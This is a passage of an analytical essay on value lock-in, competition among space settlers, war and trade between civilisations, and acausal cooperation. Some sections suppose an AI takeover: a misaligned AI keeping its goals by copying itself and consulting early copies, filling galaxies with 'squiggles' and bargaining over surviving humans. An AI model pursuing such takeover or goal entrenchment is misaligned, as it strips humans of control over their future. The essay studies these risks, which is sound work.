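Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and unforeseen physical events might disrupt the society. Aliens are the most likely threat over such periods. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are more confident that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per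 cent. These are personal judgements about feasibility, so the chance that anyone builds such a society is lower.

A tiny yearly risk could still end lock-in long before a trillion years had passed. *Until the stars burn out* gives a simple formula for how long a locked-in state would last if it had a constant chance *k* of ending each year:

*expected duration ≈ 1/k years*

To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the state would need a yearly risk below about one in ten million. For an AI far more capable than humans, *Until the stars burn out* guesses that the yearly risk lies between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion, and gives this range only about even odds of being right. That range implies an expected duration of between 100,000 and a trillion years. In Tarsney's model, the more distant galaxies mattered much only if the yearly risk was close to one in a billion,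 which is inside this range. The risk would probably change over time, and an AI that still had rivals on Earth would face a much higher risk than one that had spread through space unopposed.

### How a misaligned AI could fix its own goals

To keep its values fixed, a misaligned AI wouldn't need to know how to give a machine human values, because it would already have goals of its own and a reason to keep them. If it wanted to calculate digits of pi, for example, it would expect to calculate fewer if a later version of it wanted something else. It could copy itself exactly, spread the copies across many sites, and consult an early copy whenever it doubted a later one. Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They say only that if humans fail at alignment, a world ruled by misaligned AIs is more likely than human politics continuing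 much as before.

An AI that had taken control from humans could preserve its goals by copying itself exactly, but only if learning didn't change them, and only until it wanted to become more capable. To build a better successor, it would have to give that successor its own goals, a form of the problem its makers had failed to solve. It might solve the problem, or refuse to improve itself until it could. If it went ahead too soon, it could lose control to its successor, as humans had to it. Several AIs might therefore succeed one another before any of them fixed its goals, and the goals that finally spread through the galaxies might not be those of the first AI.

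An AI whose goals never changed could still change its behaviour. *Until the stars burn out* gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and creates programs that suffer because they help it to make more. Later it finds that happy programs would be more efficient and replaces the suffering ones, so the lives in its galaxies go from terrible to possibly good. The reverse could also happen, so someone who knew exactly what the AI wanted might still be unable to predict how much suffering its galaxies would contain in a billion years.

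## Whether lock-in is likely, and what could undo it

Lasting values may be feasible without being likely. Someone would have to want to impose them and gain the power to do so, and the values would then have to survive the settlement of billions of galaxies. MacAskill thinks events within the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to shape the very distant future, though he isn't confident that they will. The main argument against him is that competition among settlers would change whatever values they started with.

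### Path-dependence

Many people think that, except for extinction, the effects of today's choices will fade over millions of years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his paper for Forethought, MacAskill looks for other exceptions. He counts an event only if it could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects change how good we should expect the future to be.

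He prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because he sees only a difference of degree between them. An event can also matter for ever without fixing anything in place. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building an aligned superintelligence, the winner's system of government might change many times, but the distant future could still be better or worse because of which country won.

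Almost nothing in history has lasted in this way. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable until it settles into a slot. The comparison doesn't show that history can settle like this, so his case depends on his reasons for expecting change to slow down. He thinks advanced AI could give rulers a degree of control over the future that they have never had.

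### Designed successors and edited minds

MacAskill's list of lock-in mechanisms includes constitutions enforced by AI and rulers who never age. He also expects people to gain control over what the next generation wants. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator with this power would have little need for secret police, because his subjects would sincerely approve of him.

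A generation could also lock in its values without a dictator, by designing the next generation to share them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors with the same values could end it.

People may also learn to edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind. Ordinary people might be pressured to prove their loyalty by making their hatred of some opinion permanent. Some of these changes would last because they remove any reason to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey. Such edits matter for the distant future only if the people who make them stay in power for a very long time.

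A dictator could in principle reflect on his values or give up power. Forethought thinks dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely, because a dictator never has to answer an opponent's arguments. The people most likely to seize that much power are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

MacAskill cites history as evidence that people would use these powers. Pope Innocent III called a crusade to wipe out Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect. The crusade killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Almost any values give their holders a reason to entrench them. Liberals and fascists, for example, each have a reason to make their own system permanent if they fear that the other group will take power.

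The opportunity could come soon. MacAskill puts the chance at over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years (*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the paper).

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent without knowing at the outset how to last a million years. It might begin with the means to stay in power for ten years, use that time to develop the means to stay for another 20, use those 20 to prepare for 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

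The process requires the regime to become less likely to fall in each successive term, as well as each term to be longer. Suppose each term is twice as long as the one before and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each. It passes a million years in its seventeenth term, and it has a 17 per cent chance of surviving all 17. If the risk starts at 10 per cent but halves with each term, that chance rises to 81 per cent and hardly falls over later terms.

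MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If their country built superintelligence first, and AI then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future in a way they would have liked.

### How much this century might decide

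Forethought gives MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value to be settled by 2100. The estimate is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

To see how large such a fall would be, suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and the odds are now even. If this century's events will move the chance of an excellent future to either 79 or 21 per cent, the expected variance falls by a third. This century would then be very important, but a great deal would still be undecided at the end of it.

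MacAskill attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction and AI takeover, so by his estimate those two dangers together account for less than a sixth of the total variance. Alignment in the broader sense still matters, because the choice of whose wishes an obedient AI serves would also help determine the future.

### What settling space would do

Defence-dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. One reason to expect it in space is that invading ships have to carry the fuel they need to slow down (Marginal Revolution, *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, 2026). If star systems are easy to hold, whoever gets them first might keep them indefinitely. Owners could sell or give away some of their stars, but what they had to trade would still depend on what they started with.

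The rule for sharing out the stars could then matter for billions of years. If each star belongs to whoever reaches it first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will own almost everything, and if governments auction the stars, the richest bidders will. A carefully planned division might be fairer, but it would make any mistake in the plan permanent. MacAskill thinks the stars could be shared out soon after an intelligence explosion, because the probes would need little energy to launch.

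Distance would make it hard to correct the settlers later. A government on Earth that asked its settlers in Andromeda for a report would wait five million years for the answer. Seven eighths of the affectable universe, by volume, lies more than halfway to its edge, and a message sent now to a galaxy there would arrive too late for any reply to reach Earth.

Forethought suggests that a probe could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive new instructions. But if territory is easy to hold, nobody could force the settlers to obey them. So the probes would have to carry the founders' values, perhaps as an exact copy of an AI that the settlers could consult when they disagreed. The methods for storing values without loss would work as well in another galaxy as on Earth, as long as the settlers wanted to use them. Without such methods, values could drift differently in each galaxy.

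### Selection among settlers

A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection would take over, and make the future as unpredictable as evolution, if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had worked out how this might happen among settlers in space.

His model assumes that settlers differ in what they want, or that their values can change, and that each colony acts independently. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards unclaimed star systems. The first seed to arrive gets the system, because nobody can enforce property rights ahead of a frontier that moves at a large fraction of light speed.

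Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next and *T* the time from founding a colony to founding its offspring. If a colony launches *N* seeds and *A* launches are needed for one to arrive, its average number of offspring is *N*/*A*. After enough generations, the settlers at the very front will be those with the greatest possible

*frontier speed = x / T, provided that N / A is at least 1*

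Suppose the next star system is 100 light years away, seeds travel at half of light speed, and one in ten arrives. Patient settlers stay for 1,000 years and then launch 1,000 seeds, so each colony founds 100 more and the frontier moves at 8 per cent of light speed. Hasty settlers leave after 100 years with only ten seeds, so each colony founds just one more. But their frontier moves at 33 per cent of light speed, so they reach every new system first, and settlers who pause to build something worthwhile fall behind.

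In this model, the founders' wishes stop affecting what happens at the frontier, and expansion is very wasteful. On average, only one of the seeds a leading colony launches survives to found another colony. Hanson expects few settlers to stay far behind the frontier, and those who do would be hurrying to catch up, so large regions would be left with vast unused resources.

An advantage for defenders doesn't prevent this selection, because Hanson's settlers keep whatever they reach first but still have to race for the next system. Easy defence then preserves the first arrivals' values, which the race may already have selected.

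In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition produces and that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of agriculture is a historical precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but Assadi argues that agriculture spread because farming societies could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers.

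### When values would survive the race

Selection needs many generations. Suppose a faster kind of settler begins as one in a million and gains 1 per cent on the others each generation. After three generations it is still about one in a million, but after about 1,400 it makes up half the population. Settlers who crossed the Milky Way in steps of ten light years would go through about 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs only a few, because most probes fly directly to their target galaxies. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's many short steps with long-range settlement that takes few generations.

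Selection also needs variety, and there would be none if one power launched every probe and stored its goals without error. That power could be an aligned AI serving a world government or a misaligned AI with no rivals. Selection would put values at much greater risk if a thousand independent groups launched their own probes. Hanson (2008) accepts that the mix of values among settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

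Even without coordination, settlers with other goals could copy those who want only to spread, racing until the reachable galaxies were full and then building whatever they valued. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, one of Finnveden's co-authors. The only unavoidable disadvantage is having to carry the extra instructions, and it might be tiny. If they made a probe slower by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of ten billion light years. In an endless universe even that delay would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go.

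The strategy is less effective against settlers who value nothing except spreading, sometimes called "locusts". They might burn a whole galaxy's resources to make their next probes slightly faster. Settlers who wanted those resources for something else would have to burn them too or fall behind. Two groups that both wanted to use their galaxies would gain by agreeing not to race, but locusts would gain nothing, so somebody would have to stop them from being created or from growing powerful.

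How much locusts would win depends on how much faster the extra fuel lets them travel. Raising a probe from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about three and a half times the kinetic energy and makes it less than 1 per cent faster. If two civilisations started expanding at the same time and one had this advantage, the border between them would move by about a quarter of 1 per cent of the distance between their homes. Locusts would therefore gain little from burning galaxies if all settlers could already travel close to light speed. They would gain far more if better shielding or stronger engines let them travel twice as fast as everyone else. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls it trivially true that selection favours some values but leaves open how strong the effect is.

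Assadi identifies three ways to escape an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants, or several powers could agree to avoid them. Failing both, defence might be so easy that groups could ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If none of these conditions holds, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could still choose their future. That gives a minimum probability:

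*chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong coordination × chance of no strong defensive advantage*

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who put them at 60, 50 and 50 per cent must accept at least a 15 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. These numbers are invented, since Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. The third safeguard, easy defence, is also weaker in space than it looks, because it protects a group's values only once the group has territory to defend.

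Agreements between powers may be hard to verify, even with advanced AI. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could confirm an object as a warhead when it contained very little nuclear material. Rival powers that jointly built an AI to enforce a treaty would have to rule out tricks like this in a far more complicated system.

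A civilisation that solved all these problems might still meet a stronger civilisation, which could end an order that had been stable for a billion years. Assadi notes that the same challenges would return at every meeting with another civilisation, a point he credits to Finnveden.

### Narrowing beliefs in today's AI

Values might also narrow without a dictator or a race. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between people and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users take this as independent support for opinions they already held.

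In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence, but each person also listens to the AI, which listens to all of them. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's view as being as reliable as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

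*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. More evidence doesn't help, because the loop makes everyone's confidence grow faster than the evidence justifies. The result assumes people never realise the AI is repeating their own views. Trust may also fall as the group grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people, and another copy of it to act as an expert who summarised the group's opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the expert and revised their views on four contested claims from an online debating forum, one of which was that population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on every topic converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, opinions started in two camps balanced around the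 middle, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

The evidence from real people is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through one website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

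They call this early-stage evidence and don't know why variety dropped after the updates. Users might have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing their beliefs. Even a real narrowing of beliefs over one year would be almost no evidence about the next million years. It could still matter indirectly if it left the people who choose the goals of a much more powerful AI with fewer ideas to choose from.

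### Whether lock-in would be good

The methods that could protect a ban on torture for a billion years could also protect a torturer's rule. Whether to lock in values now depends partly on how good present values are and whether change would improve them. Suppose locking in today's values would secure a future worth 10 per cent of the best possible one, and leaving them open would lead to a future worth either 60 or 2 per cent. Leaving them open then has the higher expected value if the chance of the better outcome is more than about 14 per cent.

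Leaving the future open doesn't ensure that people will choose what happens. If nobody restrains the race for the galaxies, locusts might win it. So anyone who wants humanity to have time to reflect may need to entrench a few rules, such as a ban on creating locusts, while leaving most questions open. An institution that enforced these rules would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Assadi also doubts that such efforts would achieve much. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition may fail too.

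### Keeping options open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes several ways to delay choices that would be hard to reverse. He expects many of his suggestions to turn out misguided or even harmful.

One safeguard against lock-in is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He favours the same approach to AI rights and the ownership of space.

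Expiry dates have drawbacks. A law that protected digital minds would lapse along with the bad laws if its supporters had lost power by the renewal date. A government with ten years of secure control could use that time to decide who votes on the renewal, which is how lock-in escape velocity works. And 20 years could be far too long if AI were making a century's progress in a decade. MacAskill suggests a law could instead expire after computers had done a set amount of work.

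MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion, to give people and institutions more time to react. Governments may want this too, since an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. But each country would fear that its rivals were speeding ahead in secret. One solution is to let a single country lead by enough that it can slow down without being overtaken, in return for its promise to share power and wealth afterwards. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The danger is that the leader gains enough power to break its promise.

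Forethought proposes limits on early claims to resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured even a small part of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting. Governments could agree on a limit that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because officials consider rapid expansion extremely unlikely in the next few decades. For the same reason, they don't discuss the larger proposals seriously.

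If there are no neighbouring civilisations, we would lose only a tiny share of the galaxies by waiting a thousand years to launch. Enforcing the wait is a much bigger problem, because a single group might be able to launch alone, and if a ban stopped everyone else, that group would get the galaxies.

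## War, borders and trade when civilisations meet

Settlers from Earth who travelled far enough might reach space that another civilisation already held. Under the grabby aliens model, this would happen in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The two civilisations could fight, agree on a border and ignore each other, or trade. Trade bears most directly on alignment, because it might recover some of what humanity would lose to a misaligned AI.

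### Why Soares expects trade

Soares expects no serious violence between aliens and humans who have an aligned superintelligence, whatever the aliens want. He assumes both sides would have had enough time to reach the limits of technology before they met. He doubts that even the best technology could destroy a rival that holds many galaxies without using a lot of resources. A long war would use up resources both sides wanted for other purposes, so each would get more of what it wanted by negotiating.

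This argument doesn't require goodwill. Soares's best guess is that most aliens would be sorry to find us, and would have given up a significant number of galaxies to wipe out life on Earth before humans could leave it. They would trade grudgingly, because they couldn't kill us. The intelligent ants in his example would likewise keep a treaty with humans only because humans could enforce it. A smaller number of aliens might be friendly.

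People often fight wars they can see aren't worth fighting, and aliens might do the same. Soares replies that finding profitable bargains is a skill like any other technology, and that an ambitious species will develop it. This answers the worry about wars that start from anger or poor judgement, but not about a civilisation that wants its neighbour destroyed, say for religious reasons, and so wouldn't regard the war as a waste.

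The argument also assumes the two sides are roughly equal. Humans without superintelligence wouldn't be, so Soares expects them to lose their region.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

Known physics seems to allow three ways of attacking the Milky Way from Andromeda: beams of light, fast projectiles and invasion ships.

Collectors around billions of stars could power lasers that converged on one spot. At 10³⁵ watts, they would deliver enough energy to break up the Earth in a few thousandths of a second. The target would get no warning, because no signal could outrun the beam. But the attackers would have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after five million years, but a habitat with an engine might not. If it changed its speed by one metre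 per second soon after the light left, it would be about 160 billion kilometres from where the attackers expected it, roughly a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

A projectile can steer towards a moving target as it gets closer. But at 90 per cent of light speed, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defenders might have a long time to prepare. If they blinded its sensors or disabled its engine, a sideways push of one metre per second, a light year from the target, would make it miss by 35,000 kilometres. The push would take far less energy than the launch.

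Invasion ships have to slow down, and their exhaust would point towards the galaxy they were invading, perhaps for thousands of years. Any ships that survived would then have to build an army among the defenders' factories.

A civilisation that expected an attack and spread itself over billions of moving habitats could therefore probably hold out using far fewer resources than the attacker. An AI that wanted only microscopic squiggles would probably make fewer by invading such a neighbour than by staying at home. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin, 2018) cites an earlier analysis by Korhonen that also found interstellar war unlikely.

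These conclusions could be wrong even if there are no surprises in physics. The most efficient computers may be huge structures that are hard to move, in which case staying safe would take great effort. An attacker with far greater resources might overwhelm the defences. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists threats that could conceivably ruin a civilisation spanning one galaxy or several. If a hostile neighbour could set off one of these with little effort, Soares's argument would fail.

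Defence is also weaker at short range. Between neighbouring stars, attackers' information about their target is only a few years out of date, so two civilisations that shared a galaxy would have more to fear from each other than two in separate galaxies. A civilisation confined to one planet would be an easy target. Aliens with large enough telescopes could have detected life on Earth hundreds of millions of years ago, so the lack of an attack is some evidence that no hostile civilisations are nearby.

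### A border both sides would accept

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about wars on Earth. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both would avoid the losses of war by agreeing beforehand on its likely result.

Suppose two civilisations dispute a border region worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost it 20. Going to war is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 30. In general, if side A wins with probability *p*, the region is worth *V* to each side, and war costs the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, both prefer peace when:

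*pV − cᴬ < A's share < pV + cᴮ*

This range is as wide as the two costs added together, so there is always room for agreement if war is costly. But the agreement needn't be fair. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would demand at least 60, while B would expect to gain nothing by fighting and might have to give up the whole region.

The range also narrows when the prize is large compared with the cost of fighting. If the region were worth 1,000 to each side, war still cost 20 and the odds were even, neither side would accept less than 48 per cent. Misjudging the odds could then more easily lead to war.

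Fearon assumes that neither side would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a guaranteed share. Some goals would break this assumption. An AI that cared only about controlling every star within reach would not value controlling half of them, so it might fight even at poor odds.

### Why rational civilisations might still fight

One reason rational states may fail to reach a bargain is that each knows things the other doesn't and has a motive to mislead. In the border example, if both civilisations were certain of winning, each would demand at least 80, and no split would satisfy both.

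In Fearon's example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's abilities. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win might have made the plan fail. With the costs in the border example, a side that was 95 per cent confident would demand at least 75 and one that was 50 per cent confident would demand at least 30, which is more than the total available.

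Mature AI would remove part of this problem. Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds, so better reasoning would end disputes caused by one side's analysts being wrong. Two civilisations at the limits of technology would also have no secret inventions, and each could count the other's stars. But a civilisation that protects itself by hiding its habitats can't prove how strong it is without showing an enemy where to aim. It could also lie about how much it wanted the region.

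States may also fail to agree because they can't trust each other's promises. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacked first had an 80 per cent chance of winning the border region. Each side could then expect 60 from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 gives both that much. If striking first gave only a 65 per cent chance of winning, each could expect 45, and a roughly equal split would hold. A first strike would gain little against a civilisation of scattered, moving habitats, but could be decisive against one that still lived around its stars.

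A shift in the balance of power can also lead to war. A civilisation that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep to today's terms, so its neighbour may prefer to fight now. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. New inventions would no longer shift the balance between mature civilisations, but it could still shift if one was filling empty galaxies while the other had run out of room.

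Gaining some territory can shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A few star systems inside a rival's galaxy could give a similar advantage, because beams fired from there could reach their targets in years or centuries instead of millions of years. Fearon notes that this danger arises only if the two sides can't trade territory in pieces too small to change the odds of winning a war by much.

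If civilisations could trust a jointly built AI to guard the border and punish whoever broke their agreement, they could make credible commitments much more easily than states ever have. Before such an AI exists, the danger of war may be greatest among rivals on Earth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before advanced AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because rivals can't make credible promises.

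Fearon is less convinced that states fight because a prize can't be divided. One side can usually compensate the other with money or another concession, or they can draw lots, as mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems, since a lottery, for instance, only works if the loser accepts the result. Galaxies are easy to divide, and even disputes over values can allow partial concessions, so the Babyeaters, for example, could agree to eat fewer of their children.

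*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds that keeping the peace can take a lot of resources. If two sides split 100 evenly but each eventually used up 50 guarding the border, both would be left with nothing. A war that permanently removed the need for guards would be worth 30 to each. But if neither side could eliminate the other, both would bear the losses of the war and still have to guard the border afterwards.

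### What civilisations could trade

Shipping goods between galaxies would rarely make sense. Launching one tonne at 99 per cent of light speed takes nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, and the receiver could build almost anything from local matter.

Information is much easier to send than physical goods. Two mature civilisations would already know most of the same physics and mathematics, so they would have more reason to exchange what differs between them, such as art, history or records of how life evolved. Receivers would need to be careful, though. Turchin warns that a message could persuade them to build a computer and run a hostile AI on it. He thinks this mainly threatens civilisations that have computers but no advanced AI, such as humanity today.

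Civilisations could also trade by changing how they use their own territory. Suppose humans care about the welfare of all minds, while their neighbours care about a certain kind of crystal. The neighbours run trillions of digital workers and could make them happy without giving up much. In return, humans could build their habitats partly out of the crystals. Both sides would get something they wanted without sending any matter across the border. But such a moral trade could be hard to check, because humans couldn't tell through a telescope whether the workers were happy, even if their neighbours could see the crystals that way.

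A promise not to do something could be worth even more. Suppose the neighbours have a practice that is worth 1 unit to them but does 10 units of harm by human standards. If humans paid them 4 to stop, the neighbours would gain 3 (4 minus 1) and humans would gain 6 (10 minus 4). Any payment between 1 and 10 would benefit both sides.

### How the same bargain becomes a threat

Now suppose the neighbours don't enjoy the practice, and carrying it out would leave them worse off by 1. They might still threaten to start it unless humans paid them 4. The table shows each result relative to a world with neither the practice nor a payment.

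| What happens | Result for the neighbours | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours enjoy the practice and continue it | +1 | −10 |
| Humans pay them to stop | +4 | −4 |
| The neighbours dislike the practice but threaten it, and humans pay | +4 | −4 |
| Humans refuse, and the neighbours carry out the threat | −1 | −10 |
| Humans refuse, and the neighbours back down | 0 | 0 |

Paying neighbours who really enjoy the practice prevents harm that would have happened anyway. If they are only making a threat, the payment looks the same, but humans would have been better off if the neighbours had never heard of them.

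Technology that lets civilisations make binding promises could help them keep a peace treaty, but it could also make extortion easier by letting them make binding threats. If a neighbouring civilisation made a threat that wasn't binding and humans refused its demand, it would lose by carrying out the threat, so humans might expect it to back down.

Humans could commit in advance never to give in to threats. If the neighbours believed this, they would have no reason to make threats. But if the neighbours had already committed to carrying out a threat, both sides would suffer the worst result in the table. Humans would also have to tell threats from honest offers, and the neighbours could make this harder by designing successors who really enjoyed the practice.

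The more a civilisation cares about, the more others can threaten. One that cares about every mind is vulnerable to threats against any of them. A squiggle-making AI wouldn't give up anything to prevent torture, so nobody could gain by threatening it with torture, though threats against its squiggles might work.

### Whether trade makes alignment matter less

Suppose an aligned AI and a misaligned AI would each meet the same neighbouring civilisations. By human standards, humanity's region is worth 100 under the aligned AI and nothing under the misaligned one, which makes squiggles. The aligned AI gives the neighbours resources worth 3 in exchange for changes that humans value at 10, which raises the total to 107. The misaligned AI makes an equally good trade, but it gets more squiggles, which are worth nothing to humans. Trade therefore widens the gap between the two futures from 100 to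 107.

Trade with a misaligned AI recovers human value only if some party wants that value and has something to offer for it. People who had survived a takeover would want it but have little to offer. In the border model, suppose 100 units are at stake and the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, but would lose 1 unit by fighting. It would accept no less than 98 units, so humans could keep at most 2. The usual gains from peace would go almost entirely to the AI. There is also little reason to count on force, since MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with the right moral views would be more likely to win a fight.

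Even friendly aliens who wanted what humans want and had galaxies to trade would find it hard to buy much from a squiggle-maker. It would give up a galaxy only in return for at least a galaxy's worth of squiggles elsewhere. The aliens would have to fill one of their own galaxies with squiggles to get one they could fill with happy lives, so they would do just as well to fill their own with happy lives and not trade.

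The aliens could do better by trading for things that the AI could easily give up and that they couldn't find elsewhere, such as the Earth itself, records of human culture, or any surviving humans. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving one of them alone. The trade would work only if the aliens arrived, or the AI expected them, before it had destroyed what they wanted. Such a deal could matter enormously to any humans who survived, but nearly all of the galaxies would still be full of squiggles.

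An AI with easier goals to satisfy might sell much more. If it wanted only to keep one stone tower standing, it might hand over most of its galaxies for a reliable guarantee that nobody would touch the tower. Trade could then close much of the gap between the outcomes of an aligned and a misaligned AI, as long as the buyers wanted to use the galaxies in ways humans would value. Grudging trading partners like Soares's ants would instead use them for their own purposes.

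A misaligned AI could also make things worse outside humanity's region. In his story of the ants and the Fuzzies, Soares would have humans bargain for the Fuzzies' lives because a war to save them would be wasteful. A squiggle-making AI in humanity's place would have no interest in giving up resources to save them.

### Whether it would be good to have neighbours

Soares thinks it would probably be better for humanity to meet aliens than to be alone, even though humanity would have fewer galaxies. He values the chance to know minds that humans didn't create. He also thinks people may care a great deal about aliens getting a fair share of the universe. As evidence, he points to how much people enjoy stories about meeting aliens, though he accepts that this kind of excitement can mislead.

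He values human territory more than alien territory. In a universe shared with the ants, he would expect most of the value to come from humans and from contact between the two species. If humanity's region were three times as large as the ants', he doubts that humans should give up a third of it to make the two regions equal in size.

His preference for company therefore makes sense only if contact is worth a great deal. Suppose humanity would score 100 with the whole region to itself, and aliens take half. Humanity's half is then worth 50. On the two scorings invented earlier for Soares's estimates, the aliens' half would add about 10 or about 1, so contact would have to add roughly another 40 or 49 to make up for the lost territory.

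If the value of a future rises in proportion to the number of galaxies well used, conversation and trade would have to be very valuable to make up for losing half of the region. This is much more plausible if value levels off, because half of the region could then provide nearly as much value as the whole, and even a modest benefit from contact would outweigh the loss.

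## Trade without contact, and whether it would protect humans from a misaligned AI

Civilisations may take hundreds of millions of years to meet and start trading. Some decision theorists think they could also cooperate without ever exchanging a signal, each acting on its reasoning about what the other would do. They call this acausal trade. If it works, it could matter much sooner, because a misaligned AI might consider such a bargain shortly after taking power, when deciding whether to leave humans alive.

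### A choice between near-copies

Imagine two copies of a program on computers with no connection between them. Each has to cooperate or defect, and scores points as follows:

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other copy does, each scores more by defecting, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, and copies that follow it get 1 each. But the copies run the same code on the same inputs, so they always make the same choice, and the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating. In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher defends cooperation in cases like this, arguing that a choice can be a means to an end without causing it.

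The copies needn't be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating scores 3*r* on average and defecting scores *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

### Cooperation across a large universe

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld extended this reasoning to the whole universe. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes his proposal, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, as a way to get more of what one values by cooperating with agents one can never physically affect. A large enough universe would contain, besides any exact copies of us, many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. When a person decides to help such agents, she gains evidence that those who reason like her are deciding to help people with her values.

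Suppose one civilisation wants gardens and another, too far away ever to contact, wants concert halls. Each has 100 galaxies and cares about what happens in both regions. A civilisation's score is the square root of the number of galaxies devoted to what it wants in its own region, plus the same for the other region. If both use all their galaxies for what they want themselves, each scores 10. If each devotes ten galaxies to what the other wants, each scores √90 + √10, or about 12.6. An even split gives each of them about 14.1.

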